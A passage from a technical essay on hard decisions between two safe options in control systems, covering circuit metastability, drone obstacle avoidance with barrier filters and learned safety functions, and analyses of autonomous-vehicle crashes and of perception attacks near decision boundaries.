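The most common suggestion is a rule such as "if you can't decide, stop". The driver must then decide whether he is undecided, and that decision also depends on a continuous input. If the drone brakes whenever it is within 5 cm of the centre line, it has two switching boundaries, at −5 and +5 cm, instead of one at zero.

Randomness, which others suggest as a solution, does not stop the donkey from starving by accident, just as gusts of wind do not remove the drone's unsafe band. It only prevents anyone from starving the donkey deliberately, because nobody can place it precisely enough, much as tiny vibrations keep a ball from staying balanced on a knife edge. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, which they wrote in 1976, treat noise as another input that nobody can predict.

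They also answer a more technical objection. A *flip-flop*, the circuit that stores one bit, always ends up in one of two states, so its final state jumps as its starting voltage changes. But its state at any fixed time varies continuously with the starting voltage. The closer the circuit starts to the balance point, the longer it takes to reach its final state.

Lamport argues that quantum measurement does not guarantee a decision within a fixed time either, even though measuring an electron's spin gives only "up" or "down". In his example, a device uses a magnet to send the electron to one of two detectors. To get an answer within a fixed time, the device must confine the electron's starting position. By the uncertainty principle, the electron's speed then has no upper limit, so there is some chance that it flies between the detectors before the magnet has deflected it far enough. Lamport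 offers the example to make his view plausible, not as a general proof.

The problem doesn't arise when a mixture of the options is acceptable. For example, someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each.

### How long a circuit stays undecided

Computer engineers call this the *arbiter problem*. An arbiter is a circuit that makes a discrete choice from a continuous input, such as deciding which of two signals arrived first. A computer makes such a choice when it checks whether a keyboard or other device has sent a signal. If the signal is changing at that moment, a wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts may carry 2.5 volts, which some parts of the computer read as 0 and others as 1. Engineers call this undecided state *metastability*.

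Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, proves that no arbiter can meet a fixed deadline if its behaviour is repeatable and its components are Lipschitz continuous. A third output meaning "I don't know" or "flip a coin" does not help. He also describes an idealised device that decides as fast as the theorem allows, up to a constant factor. Its state x starts at zero and obeys three rules:

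1. When the first signal arrives, x moves at speed 1, upwards for one signal and downwards for the other.
2. When the second signal arrives, x starts to move away from zero at the rate Lx.
3. The decision is complete when x reaches +1 or −1.

If the signals arrive ε seconds apart, x has size ε when the second one arrives and size εe^(Lt) a time t later. The device therefore decides about (1/L) ln(1/ε) seconds after the second signal arrives. Making ε ten times smaller adds 2.3/L seconds, and if the signals arrive together, the device never decides. The drone that moves sideways at k times its distance from the centre line obeys the same equation, with k in place of L.

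Long delays are rare because few inputs fall so close to the balance point. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, gives the probability that an undecided circuit is still undecided after a time t as e^(−t/τ), where τ is a time constant of the circuit. Designers therefore add a *synchroniser*, which waits before it passes a signal on. The average time between failures is

e^(S/τ) / (T_W F_C F_D).

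Here S is the waiting time, F_C is the clock frequency, and F_D is the number of times the input changes per second. T_W is the length of the window around each clock tick in which an input change can leave the circuit undecided.

Ginosar works through two cases, both with a clock that ticks a billion times per second. The first is a fast chip whose input changes 100 million times per second. The second is a chip slowed by low voltage and heat, whose input changes 1,000 times per second.

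| Circuit | Waiting time | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fast chip, τ = 10 ps | 1 ns | 4 × 10²⁹ years |
| Slow chip, τ = 100 ps | 1 ns | 1–2 minutes |
| Slow chip, τ = 100 ps | 2 ns | about 1 month |
| Slow chip, τ = 100 ps | 3 ns | over 1,000 years |

The fast chip enters the undecided state two million times per second, but waiting one nanosecond gives it a hundred time constants to settle. According to slides by Kinniment (2009), waiting about 35 time constants is enough to limit a single synchroniser to one failure a century.

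Poor designs still fail. Ginosar describes a spacecraft that lost its power supply in a test before launch. Two synchronisers had read the same signal in parallel and settled on different values, so too many units switched on at once. A drone could have a similar fault if its steering and braking programs each chose independently which side to take.

Engineers can also let a circuit take as long as it needs to decide, which usually adds little delay. But *Newtonian arbiters cannot be proven correct* argues that no arbiter built from continuous physical processes can be perfectly reliable, even without a deadline.

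### The objection from digital controllers

A drone's computer can store the drone's position as a number, compare it with zero, and command "left" or "right". Because the command has no intermediate values, a digital controller seems to avoid the limits on continuous policies.

Within the program, the continuity argument doesn't apply to the comparison, because its inputs are already discrete. Lamport explains that a stored bit normally has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer doesn't read the bit while its voltage is changing.

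The step that turns a physical signal into digits is still continuous. An *analogue-to-digital converter* compares the sensor's voltage with a set of reference voltages. Analog Devices' *Less Than One In A Quadrillion* explains that a comparison takes longer the closer the two voltages are. If time runs out before the comparison finishes, the result may be neither 0 nor 1, and the error can spread through the converter.

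Bund, Lenzen and Medina (2026) show in *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* that one undecided bit can leave every bit of a sum undecided. In binary, 26 and 27 differ only in the last digit. If that digit is undecided and the computer adds 37, the sum should be 63 or 64. These differ in seven binary digits, so an ordinary adding circuit leaves all seven undecided, and later circuits may read any number from 0 to 127. With a different code and a circuit designed for it, the uncertainty doesn't grow. In their example, adding 37 to a number that may be 25 or 26 gives 62 or 63. They stress that no digital circuit can avoid, resolve or detect this undecided state, called metastability, with certainty, but a circuit can keep its effects small.

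The remaining risk is tiny. Analog Devices, which makes converters, describes tests that can establish an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per reading. At 2.6 billion readings per second, such a test takes at least 14 days to reach 95% confidence. If the drone's converter were as reliable and took 100 readings per second, it would make about one error every 320,000 years. The chance of any conversion error in a 3-second flight would be 3 × 10⁻¹³, and the next reading would usually correct it. A continuous policy that steers at k = 2 per second crashes from a 3 mm band of starting positions, or about 7 in every 10,000 if starts are spread evenly, which makes a crash more than two billion times as likely as a conversion error.

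The error rate is an average over many input voltages, and the rate for a particular input can be much higher. Kinniment warns that "malicious" inputs can cause metastability every time. Even then, the designer can make failure exponentially rarer by having the circuit wait a little longer.

A neural network that outputs the steering command directly is still nearly continuous when it runs on a digital computer. The computer rounds the output, but in the usual 32-bit format the rounding steps are less than a millionth of the value, so the command still passes through a great many values in the unsafe gap as the drone's position changes. To obtain a jump of 0.67 m/s, the designer has to add a comparison, such as choosing the option with the higher score. The smoothness of a learned policy therefore comes from its design, which an engineer can change. Buridan's principle limits any continuous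 physical device, but waiting a few nanoseconds can make its effect negligible.

The proofs for hybrid controllers with memory rely on the same distinction. They assume that the memory switches perfectly. Branicky notes that some reasonable mathematical models with both discrete and continuous parts allow a reliable arbiter. A real circuit only approximates such a switch, though it can do so extremely well.

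### Slowing down in front of the tree

Stopping when undecided helps the drone because it can hover in front of the tree before choosing a side. The same rule doesn't help the driver at the crossing, since a car halfway between waiting and crossing is on the track.

Lamport describes a driver who adjusts his speed continuously according to how close he will come to the tree, so that he always stops before he can hit it. He may then wait a long time before he chooses a side.

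Suppose the drone can brake at 4 m/s². From 5 m/s, it needs 5²/(2 × 4) ≈ 3.1 m to stop. If it sees the tree 15 m ahead, it can fly another 11.9 m before it must brake, which gives it about 2.4 seconds to decide. A drone that couldn't brake would have nearly as long, 2.25 seconds, because it would reach the tree in 3 seconds and need 0.75 seconds to move clear from the centre line at its top sideways speed of 0.8 m/s. But if it were still undecided by then, it would crash, while a drone that can brake would stop and only lose time.

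The braking must itself be continuous, or the drone would need to decide whether it was undecided. Let d be the distance to a stopping point just short of the trunk. Let w be 0 when the drone is within 0.6 m of the centre line, rise evenly to 1 at 1 m, and stay at 1 beyond that. The drone then limits its forward speed to

v = √(8d + 25w), but never more than 5 m/s.

On the centre line, w = 0, so the drone brakes at 4 m/s² over the last 3.1 m and stops at d = 0. At 0.7 m from the centre line, w = 0.25, so it brakes over the last 2.3 m and passes the tree at 2.5 m/s. At 1 m or more, it doesn't brake. Every intermediate speed is safe, because only drones already clear of the trunk continue past it. A real drone would need reserve braking power in case a gust pushed it back towards the trunk.

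Suppose the drone also moves sideways at k = 2 per second. If it starts 1 mm from the centre line, it needs about 3.2 seconds to move 0.6 m to the side. At a constant 5 m/s it would hit the tree after 3 seconds, but the speed limit keeps it short of the trunk until it has moved far enough aside to pass, so it flies on without stopping. If it starts a thousandth of a millimetre from the line, it stops after 3.6 seconds, drifts sideways for another 3 seconds, and then passes. Only a drone exactly on the line waits forever, which is consistent with the theorem about the ring of robots.

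The time left to decide falls quickly as speed increases:

| Speed | Braking distance | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 1.1 m | 4.6 s |
| 5 m/s | 3.1 m | 2.4 s |
| 8 m/s | 8.0 m | 0.9 s |
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 0.25 s |

Above about 11 m/s, the drone can't stop within 15 m at all.

### When stopping is not an option

A fixed-wing aircraft needs forward speed to stay in the air, so Lamport's argument about the airplane and the balloon fully applies to it. A car on a motorway with traffic close behind can stop, but stopping is dangerous. Its driver must choose between braking and swerving, and doing a little of each may avoid neither the obstacle nor the car behind. A yellow traffic light creates a similar problem, because a driver who brakes too late or too gently stops in the junction. At the railway crossing, the driver has already stopped, and the danger begins when he sets off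 again.

Stopping can also cause a deadlock when both sides can move. Two people who meet in a corridor will stop before they collide, but Lamport notes that they may take arbitrarily long to get past each other.

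## Safety filters and learned safety estimates

A drone with a *safety filter* can also come to a standstill in front of a stationary obstacle. The filter changes a proposed action as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. Engineers can place such a filter after any policy, including a learned one, to correct the policy's mistakes.

### A barrier filter in front of the tree

A common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, the function h from earlier that is positive only inside the safe region. In each state, the filter picks the command u that is closest to the proposed command u₀ and satisfies

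dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge itself.

Suppose the drone flies slowly and can change its velocity almost instantly in any direction. Let h be its distance from a safety circle of radius 0.6 m around the trunk's centre, and let n be the unit vector that points from the trunk towards the drone. Then dh/dt = n·u, and the filter's output is

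u = u₀ + max(0, −αh − n·u₀) n.

The filter limits the speed towards the trunk to αh and leaves the sideways part of the command unchanged.

If the drone is on the centre line and the proposed command is 1 m/s straight ahead, the drone does not move sideways. With α = 1 per second, the filter starts to slow it 1 m from the circle. The remaining distance then shrinks as e^(−t), to 5 cm after 3 seconds and 2.5 mm after 6 seconds. The drone never touches the circle or gets past the tree. Unlike the drone in the previous section, which kept moving sideways as it deliberately braked, this one has no command that would take it around the trunk.

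The filter fails in another way when the forward speed is fixed at 5 m/s. If the drone is on the centre line, moving sideways does not immediately change its distance to the trunk. Close to the tree, no sideways command satisfies the condition, so the filter has no solution.

### Why filters create resting points

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out where such halts occur. They start with a *nominal controller*, whose commands would bring the robot to its goal from everywhere if there were no obstacle, and add a filter that always has a solution. For a robot that can move in any direction, the filter creates new resting points exactly where the nominal command at the obstacle's edge points straight into the obstacle. Changing α, or replacing h with another suitable function for the same safe region, does not move them.

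In the plane, at least one unwanted resting point always exists. Mestres and colleagues prove that if there is a single bounded obstacle and every such point is either stable or a saddle, there is one more saddle than stable points, so the total is odd. This agrees with the earlier Poincaré–Hopf count for a room with one obstacle.

Filters can cause other problems too. Mestres and colleagues construct one example with a flat-sided obstacle, where the robot can come to rest at any point on a line segment, and a three-dimensional example in which the robot circles forever on the surface of a ball.

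### When a push frees the robot

A small push frees a robot from a saddle unless it pushes exactly along the line that leads back to it. Suppose the drone's goal is 3 m behind the trunk's centre, and the nominal controller commands a velocity of 0.4 per second times the vector to the goal. On the safety circle, let θ be the drone's angle from the point where it would halt. The part of the command along the circle is 1.2 sin θ m/s, so with a radius of 0.6 m the angle grows at

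dθ/dt = 2 sin θ.

A drone 1 mm to one side of the resting point slides around the trunk and leaves the circle after about 3.6 seconds. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it takes about 7 seconds, so it can still miss a deadline.

A push does not free a robot from a stable resting point. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives an example with a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred 3 units from the goal. The controller is designed to lower a function V. For the same displacement, V rises six times as steeply sideways as along the line through the goal and the obstacle. In simulation, even a robot that started well away from the obstacle got stuck behind it.

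Their controller combines the barrier condition with a soft requirement to lower V, but a plain filter has the same problem. If the nominal command follows the steepest descent of V, three resting points appear on the obstacle. The one directly behind the obstacle is stable, and a saddle lies 66 degrees to either side of it. A robot on the obstacle's edge between the saddles slides back to the stable point, so a moderate push does not free it.

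Reis and colleagues explain such traps by comparing curvatures. The resting point is stable when the contour line of V bends more sharply there than the obstacle's edge does. In their example, the contour has a curvature of 1.33 and the edge 0.67. If V rose equally in all directions, its contour would have a curvature of 0.22, and the point would be a saddle. If a drone's planned route runs through the tree and its controller strongly corrects any departure from that route, the drone is in a similar position, because the controller keeps pulling it back in front of the trunk.

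Designers can remove some of these traps. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) modifies the combined controller to remove unwanted resting points from inside the safe region, although some can remain on its edge. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) uses training to improve a controller with a filter. Before training, the simulated robot got stuck at a stable point on a round obstacle from a set of starting points with positive measure. After training, every simulated trajectory reached the goal. According to the paper, the best a linear nominal controller can achieve is a single unstable resting point. Changing the nominal controller does not always remove stable traps, since Mestres and colleagues give an example of a non-convex obstacle that has one for every nominal controller.

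### Switching between barriers

A filter can avoid the halt if it keeps track of which of several barrier functions it is using. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* describes a family of such methods, called *synergistic*, in which the controller switches functions when the robot nears an unwanted resting point. The paper's own design switches between navigation functions, and it cites work that switches between barrier functions.

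For the drone, two circles are enough. Each has a radius of 1 m and contains the original safety circle. Their centres are 0.4 m from the trunk's centre, one on each side, left and right. If the nominal command is 1 m/s straight ahead, the left-hand circle's resting point is 0.4 m to the left of the centre line. A drone on the centre line meets this circle to the right of that point, where the edge slants. The filter removes the motion into the circle, and the remaining motion carries the drone to the right at 0.37 m/s.

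The drone can choose between the circles with the hysteresis rule from earlier. It uses the left-hand circle to pass on the right, and switches to the right-hand circle only when a reading is more than 0.2 m to the left. With sensor errors of at most 0.1 m, it switches before it reaches the resting point at 0.4 m. The switch is also safe, because a drone left of the centre line is further from the right-hand circle's centre than from the left-hand one's, so if it is outside the left-hand circle, it is outside both.

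### The linear safety layer of 2018

Barrier filters need a formula for h and a model of the robot's motion. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned a simple model from data instead. A network g takes the state s and predicts how the action a will change a safety signal c:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

They trained this network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, before reinforcement learning began. A "safety layer" then changes the policy's action μ as little as possible to keep the predicted signal below a limit C. If at most one constraint matters at a time, the answer is

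a = μ − λg, where λ = max(0, (g·μ + c − C) / (g·g)).

Dalal and colleagues reported no constraint violations during training in their simulations, where an object had to stay within a bounded region.

A linear constraint cannot represent an obstacle that can be passed on either side, because the actions it allows all lie on one side of a boundary. Suppose the drone again holds its sideways speed v for 3 seconds, and the signal is c = 0.6 − |y + 3v|, which must not be positive. At y = 1 cm, linearising around v = 0 gives the constraint v ≥ 0.197 m/s, which only allows the drone to pass on the right. If the policy proposes −0.33 m/s, which would pass safely on the left, the layer changes it to +0.197 m/s. At y = −1 cm, the layer only allows the drone to pass on the left.

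A network that learns the slope from random actions has the further problem of underestimating its steepness, because those actions take the drone to both sides of the tree. With speeds spread evenly between −0.8 and +0.8 m/s, the best fit at y = 1 m has a slope of −1.77, whereas the true slope near v = 0 is −3. The layer then accepts a speed of −0.2 m/s, which takes the drone to +0.4 m and into the tree.

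On the centre line, the fitted slope is zero, so computing λ requires dividing by zero. Just off the line on either side, the layer outputs a very high speed away from it. The output therefore jumps from left to right at the line, even though the network is continuous. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents the division by zero, but it also makes the output continuous, so the output passes through the unsafe gap again.

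Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for short time steps, in which an object rarely crosses an obstacle and a linear model is more accurate. But with short steps, the layer behaves much like the barrier filter and can stop the object in front of the tree.

### Value functions at a sharp boundary

Other filters learn a *safety value function*, which estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have if it acts as well as possible. A positive value means the robot can still stay safe. For a drone with 3 seconds left and a top sideways speed of 0.8 m/s, the value is 1.8 + |y| metres. This function is continuous even at the switching boundary, where it has a kink and the best action jumps.

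*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, September 2026) compared three ways to learn such functions. In one task, a simulated quadrotor flew towards a wall with a square opening 1 m wide. It had to keep a forward speed of at least 0.5 m/s, so it could not stop. The edges of the opening and the speed limits gave the safe region sharp corners.

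DeepReachMPC uses a network of sine functions, which represents slopes well, and trains it to satisfy a differential equation. The new method works backwards from the final time in short windows and trains a separate standard ReLU network for each. The third method is reinforcement learning against an adversary. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Starts kept safe | Failing starts rated safe | Successful starts rated unsafe | States verified as safe |
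|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 0.63% | 1.95% | 78.4% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 67.7% | – | 0% |
| New method | 4.82% | 0.14% | 20.4% | 3.65% |

The success rates are low because most random starts break a speed limit whatever the quadrotor does. This also makes the third column look better than it is. By these figures, about 93% of the starts that DeepReachMPC rated safe ended in failure, compared with about 3% for the new method. For the last column, a statistical test had to show that the failure rate was at most 1%.

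Feng and colleagues attribute DeepReachMPC's poor result largely to its sine functions, which produced ripples around the opening. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the methods are also trained differently. On a smoother problem with 80 state variables, DeepReachMPC's mean squared error was 0.026 and the new method's was 0.023, which fits the explanation that sine networks perform poorly mainly on sharp boundaries.

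Ripples in the value function can make a controller that follows its slope turn the wrong way. If the drone's value function has a ripple with an amplitude of 1 cm that repeats every 5 cm, the ripple's slope reaches 1.26. This exceeds the true slope of 1, so the combined slope has the wrong sign at some positions, even far from the centre line.

The new method chooses actions by predicting the next state for the two extreme values of each command and comparing the learned values there, instead of using slopes. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the drone's two predicted positions are 8 cm apart. Away from the centre line, their true values also differ by 8 cm, and the ripple can change that difference by at most 2 cm. The drone can choose the wrong side only within 1 cm of the centre line, where both sides are still open and the mistake does little harm. Much shorter steps remove this advantage.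 In another of the paper's tasks, success was 82% with steps of 0.025 seconds and 99.7% with steps of 0.05 seconds, but it fell to 79% with steps of 0.3 seconds.

The policy network also rounds its output to the nearest combination of extreme commands, so the output can jump. Feng and colleagues warn that this can cause chattering, for example when a quadrotor flies along the centre line of a narrow gate. They offer a version that can also choose the middle of each command's range.

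In the task with different time steps, two cars approach each other on a road partly blocked by a stranded vehicle, and they must decide early which one yields. The new method succeeded in 99.71% of 100,000 runs. Success fell to 9.3% when one network covered the whole 8 seconds instead of a separate network for each time window. All 286 of the new method's failures began in states that the value function had rated safe, so the safety estimate was unreliable for these rare failures despite the high success rate.

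The same method served as a filter for a simulated racing car with an overhead view of the track. On new tracks, the car crashed in 48% of runs without the filter and in none of 50 runs with it. The car only had to avoid the edges of the track, so these runs do not test a choice between two ways around an obstacle.

### A deliberately smooth safety score

Unlike methods with sharp boundaries, *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, May 2026) deliberately makes its safety score smooth. It monitors a robot arm that has learned from demonstrations to grasp objects. A network Q(s, a) estimates the lowest score the robot will reach if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The score combines whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed.

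If Q is negative, the monitor changes the action in fixed-length steps in the direction that increases Q fastest. This requires Q to have a clear and steady slope, so Ahmed and Begum limit its Lipschitz constant to 2.5 and train it to form a hill around each demonstrated action. They tested both measures from 200 unsafe states.

| Safety score | Recovered | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 20% | 170 |
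| Limited steepness | 35% | 67 |
| Limited steepness and hills | 100% | 2 |

A learned barrier function without the hills also recognised unsafe states well, but this was not enough to find safe actions. Its slope was nearly zero at 97.4% of the unsafe states, and only 6.9% of its corrections led to a safe action.

On two grasping tasks with displaced objects, the robot succeeded in 20–25% of runs without the monitor and in all runs with it, including 50 runs per task on a real robot. Some of the reported rates, such as 25% of 50, don't give a whole number of runs, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. On held-out data, Q misclassified 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe.

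Ahmed and Begum justify the smoothness by arguing that a state-action pair between two safe ones is probably safe too. This is plausible for moving a gripper a few centimetres but false for the drone. Suppose Q reaches 1, the top of its scale, at both +0.33 and −0.33 m/s on the centre line. If the Lipschitz constant is 2.5 per m/s, Q cannot fall below 1 − 2.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17 at zero, so the monitor would approve flying straight into the trunk.

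Q could become negative in the gap if the two safe speeds had lower scores or the action were scaled differently. The monitor would then push the command left or right, depending on which side of the lowest point the command was. Because the steps have a fixed length, this correction can jump. A smooth score can therefore produce an abrupt decision, but only if it is steep enough to reflect the danger between the two safe options.

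### Fewer crashes to learn from

A learned safety estimate needs examples of failure, but a policy produces fewer of them as it becomes safer. The estimate that guides the policy may then become less accurate, which can make the policy less safe again. Yang, Teh and colleagues call this the *safety paradox* in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (ICLR 2026).

They analyse the function F(x) = E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps from state x to the first violation and γ is slightly less than 1. F is close to 1 just before a crash and is 0 if none ever happens. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and we estimate F by averaging K runs, the expected relative error is at most

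|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, making a policy safer does not lower σ at states that are far from a violation but will eventually lead to one. Since μ grows, the bound rises.

The theorem's bound can be far above the actual error. Suppose γ = 0.99, K = 100, and each step has the same chance of a violation. If we lower this chance from 10% to 1%, the bound rises from 2% to about 280%. The actual average error also rises, but only from about 0.7% to 4.6%.

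Their remedy is a second policy that looks for violations while staying similar to the main one. When more than 95% of the visited states appear safe, the second policy collects half the data, and the algorithm reweights the data to correct for the difference between the two policies. Training happens in simulation, so the extra crashes do no damage.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in 14 simulated environments. Violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all of them without the second policy, and adding it made that share about ten times as high in most. The safety estimates were also more accurate in the four environments where they compared errors. Averaged over all 14 environments, the method had the fewest violations of the nine algorithms compared and a reward close to the highest.

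The paradox is especially relevant to a switching boundary. A good policy crashes only from a narrow band around the boundary, so a safety network could fail to predict these rare crashes and still have a very low average error. A second policy that must stay close to the main one may help, because a small change in the command is enough to cause a crash near the boundary but not far from it. In the paper's navigation tasks, the main policy steered around hazards and the second one cut through them, but the measurements do not separate errors near a switching boundary from errors elsewhere.

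## Perception errors and attacks near the boundary

In the examples so far, the drone receives its position as a number and already knows where the tree is. A real drone first has to find the tree in camera images or laser scans. The software that does this makes abrupt decisions of its own, and a wrong one can cause the wrong manoeuvre even if the policy is flawless.

### Discrete decisions before steering begins

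A *detector* is a network that marks possible objects and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The program sends the planner only the objects that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the planner must avoid a branch that scores 0.51 but receives no information about one that scores 0.49.

A classifier then assigns each object to a category, usually the one with the highest score. Suppose an object on the road scores 0.51 as a cyclist and 0.49 as an unknown object. In the prediction program, a cyclist continues along the road at 4 m/s and an unknown object stays where it is. If the two scores swap, the object's predicted position 3 seconds ahead changes by 12 m. A car that would have followed the cyclist may swing out to overtake a stationary object.

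A *tracker* links detections in successive images to estimate how each object moves. Suppose two people are 1 m apart near a kerb, one standing still and the other walking towards the road. If the tracker swaps them, it assigns the standing person's motion history to the walker, who then appears to be standing still. When both ways of matching detections to people fit almost equally well, an error of a few centimetres can determine which one the tracker uses.

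These steps can make a vehicle's command jump, but not necessarily where the safe action changes.

Designers can use separate thresholds for adding and dropping an object, a form of hysteresis. They can also pass every plausible category to the planner, which must then avoid each predicted position separately. Averaging the predictions for the cyclist and the unknown object would put the object 6 m further on, at a position that matches neither prediction.

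### The crash in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
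|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

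Each time the category changed, the program ignored the object's motion history when predicting a new path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crossing only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

A steady category would not have been enough, because whenever the category stayed the same for a while, the program still wrongly predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

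At 1.5 seconds before impact, the program planned to steer around the woman to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her in the car's path, and the plan no longer worked. We estimate from the recorded speeds that the car was then about 22 m away and needed about 40 m to stop within the program's braking limits.

Uber had designed the program to wait one second in such an emergency, in case of a false alarm. After that, it could brake at up to its limit of 7 m/s², but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

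This rule makes the command jump where strong braking would still help a lot. If a car braking at 7 m/s² has 1 m less than it needs to stop, it hits the obstacle at only 3.7 m/s. Under Uber's rule, the same car would slow gradually and hit the obstacle at a much higher speed. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

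- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency
- the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

This list does not include the changing categories. But the NTSB found separately that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's limitations, including the software's failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

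Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

### The crash in Mountain View, 2018

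Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on a motorway in Mountain View, California, drove into the paved triangle between two diverging lanes and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The driver had switched on Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed but requires the driver to supervise.

According to the NTSB report on this crash, Autopilot began steering left 5.9 seconds before the impact, about 170 m from the barrier. Two seconds later, the car was roughly centred between the triangle's edge lines. It no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it began to accelerate from 100 km/h towards the driver's set speed of 121 km/h. It gave no collision warning and did not brake, because its collision avoidance system was not designed to detect this kind of barrier.

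The recorded data do not establish that the crash came from a policy averaging two options, although it looks that way because both lanes were safe and the space between them was not. The NTSB could not determine exactly why the car steered as it did. The line between the car's lane and the triangle was worn, and Tesla's engineers suspected that the system had briefly lost its lane prediction, had identified a stronger line on the far side of the triangle, or both. If the system followed the wrong line, the mistake was a discrete choice in perception, and the steering then followed that choice smoothly.

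The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot steering into the triangle "due to system limitations" and to the driver's failure to respond. In its view, he relied too much on Autopilot and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It also named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention as a contributing factor. Tesla has since changed the vision software and added a warning for unusual lane lines when the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the NTSB did not know whether these changes would have prevented the crash.

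### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, the NTSB presented its findings on two fatal crashes from 2024. In both, a Ford using the driver-assistance system BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the system's failure to detect the stopped car contributed to one of the crashes, in San Antonio, but the main cause was a distracted driver who relied on the system. Ford noted that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Neither article explains why the system missed the car, so we cannot tell whether the system's detection score fell just below a threshold.

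In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. No crash occurred. Stopping gave the system time to ask, but one wrong answer from a human was enough to change the discrete decision from waiting to passing. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that robotaxis were still illegally passing stopped school buses and that federal regulators were investigating whether Waymo's software fix had worked.

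*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo cars also drove past ramp closures into construction sites. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that US regulators are examining Tesla's driver-assistance software after crashes in fog and other poor visibility. Condon's main subject, a fatal crash in Texas, shows why early accounts need caution. The driver told police that the software had been on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

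These cases do not show how common such errors are. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always overly cautious, such as stopping in a motorway lane.

None of these accounts describes a vehicle that hesitated between two safe manoeuvres. Such cases could easily go unnoticed because they would appear mainly in the software's internal scores, and Skores notes that no US federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record data during crashes.

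### Attacks that exploit the boundary

Near a switching boundary, an attacker can change a decision by causing only a small perception error. If the drone is 1 cm to the right of the centre line, a leftward error of just over 1 cm in its position estimate changes its choice from right to left.

By moving the obstacle, the attacker can place the boundary on the drone's route. If the attacker can shift the drone's position reading by up to 5 cm, and drones start evenly spread across the 4 m corridor, the attack can change the first choice in 2.5% of flights. If the attacker also puts a pole in the middle of a planned route, and drones stray from that route with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the share rises to 38%.

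Changing the drone's choice of side once does no harm while both sides are open, so an attacker must change it repeatedly or very late. Random noise seldom does this, but an attacker can tailor each error to the drone's current position.

A smooth policy is vulnerable too. Under the earlier smooth rule with k = 2 per second, a reading error e changes the drone's sideways speed to 2(y + e). If the attacker can shift the reading by 1 cm towards or past the centre line, the unsafe band grows from 3 mm to 2.3 cm.

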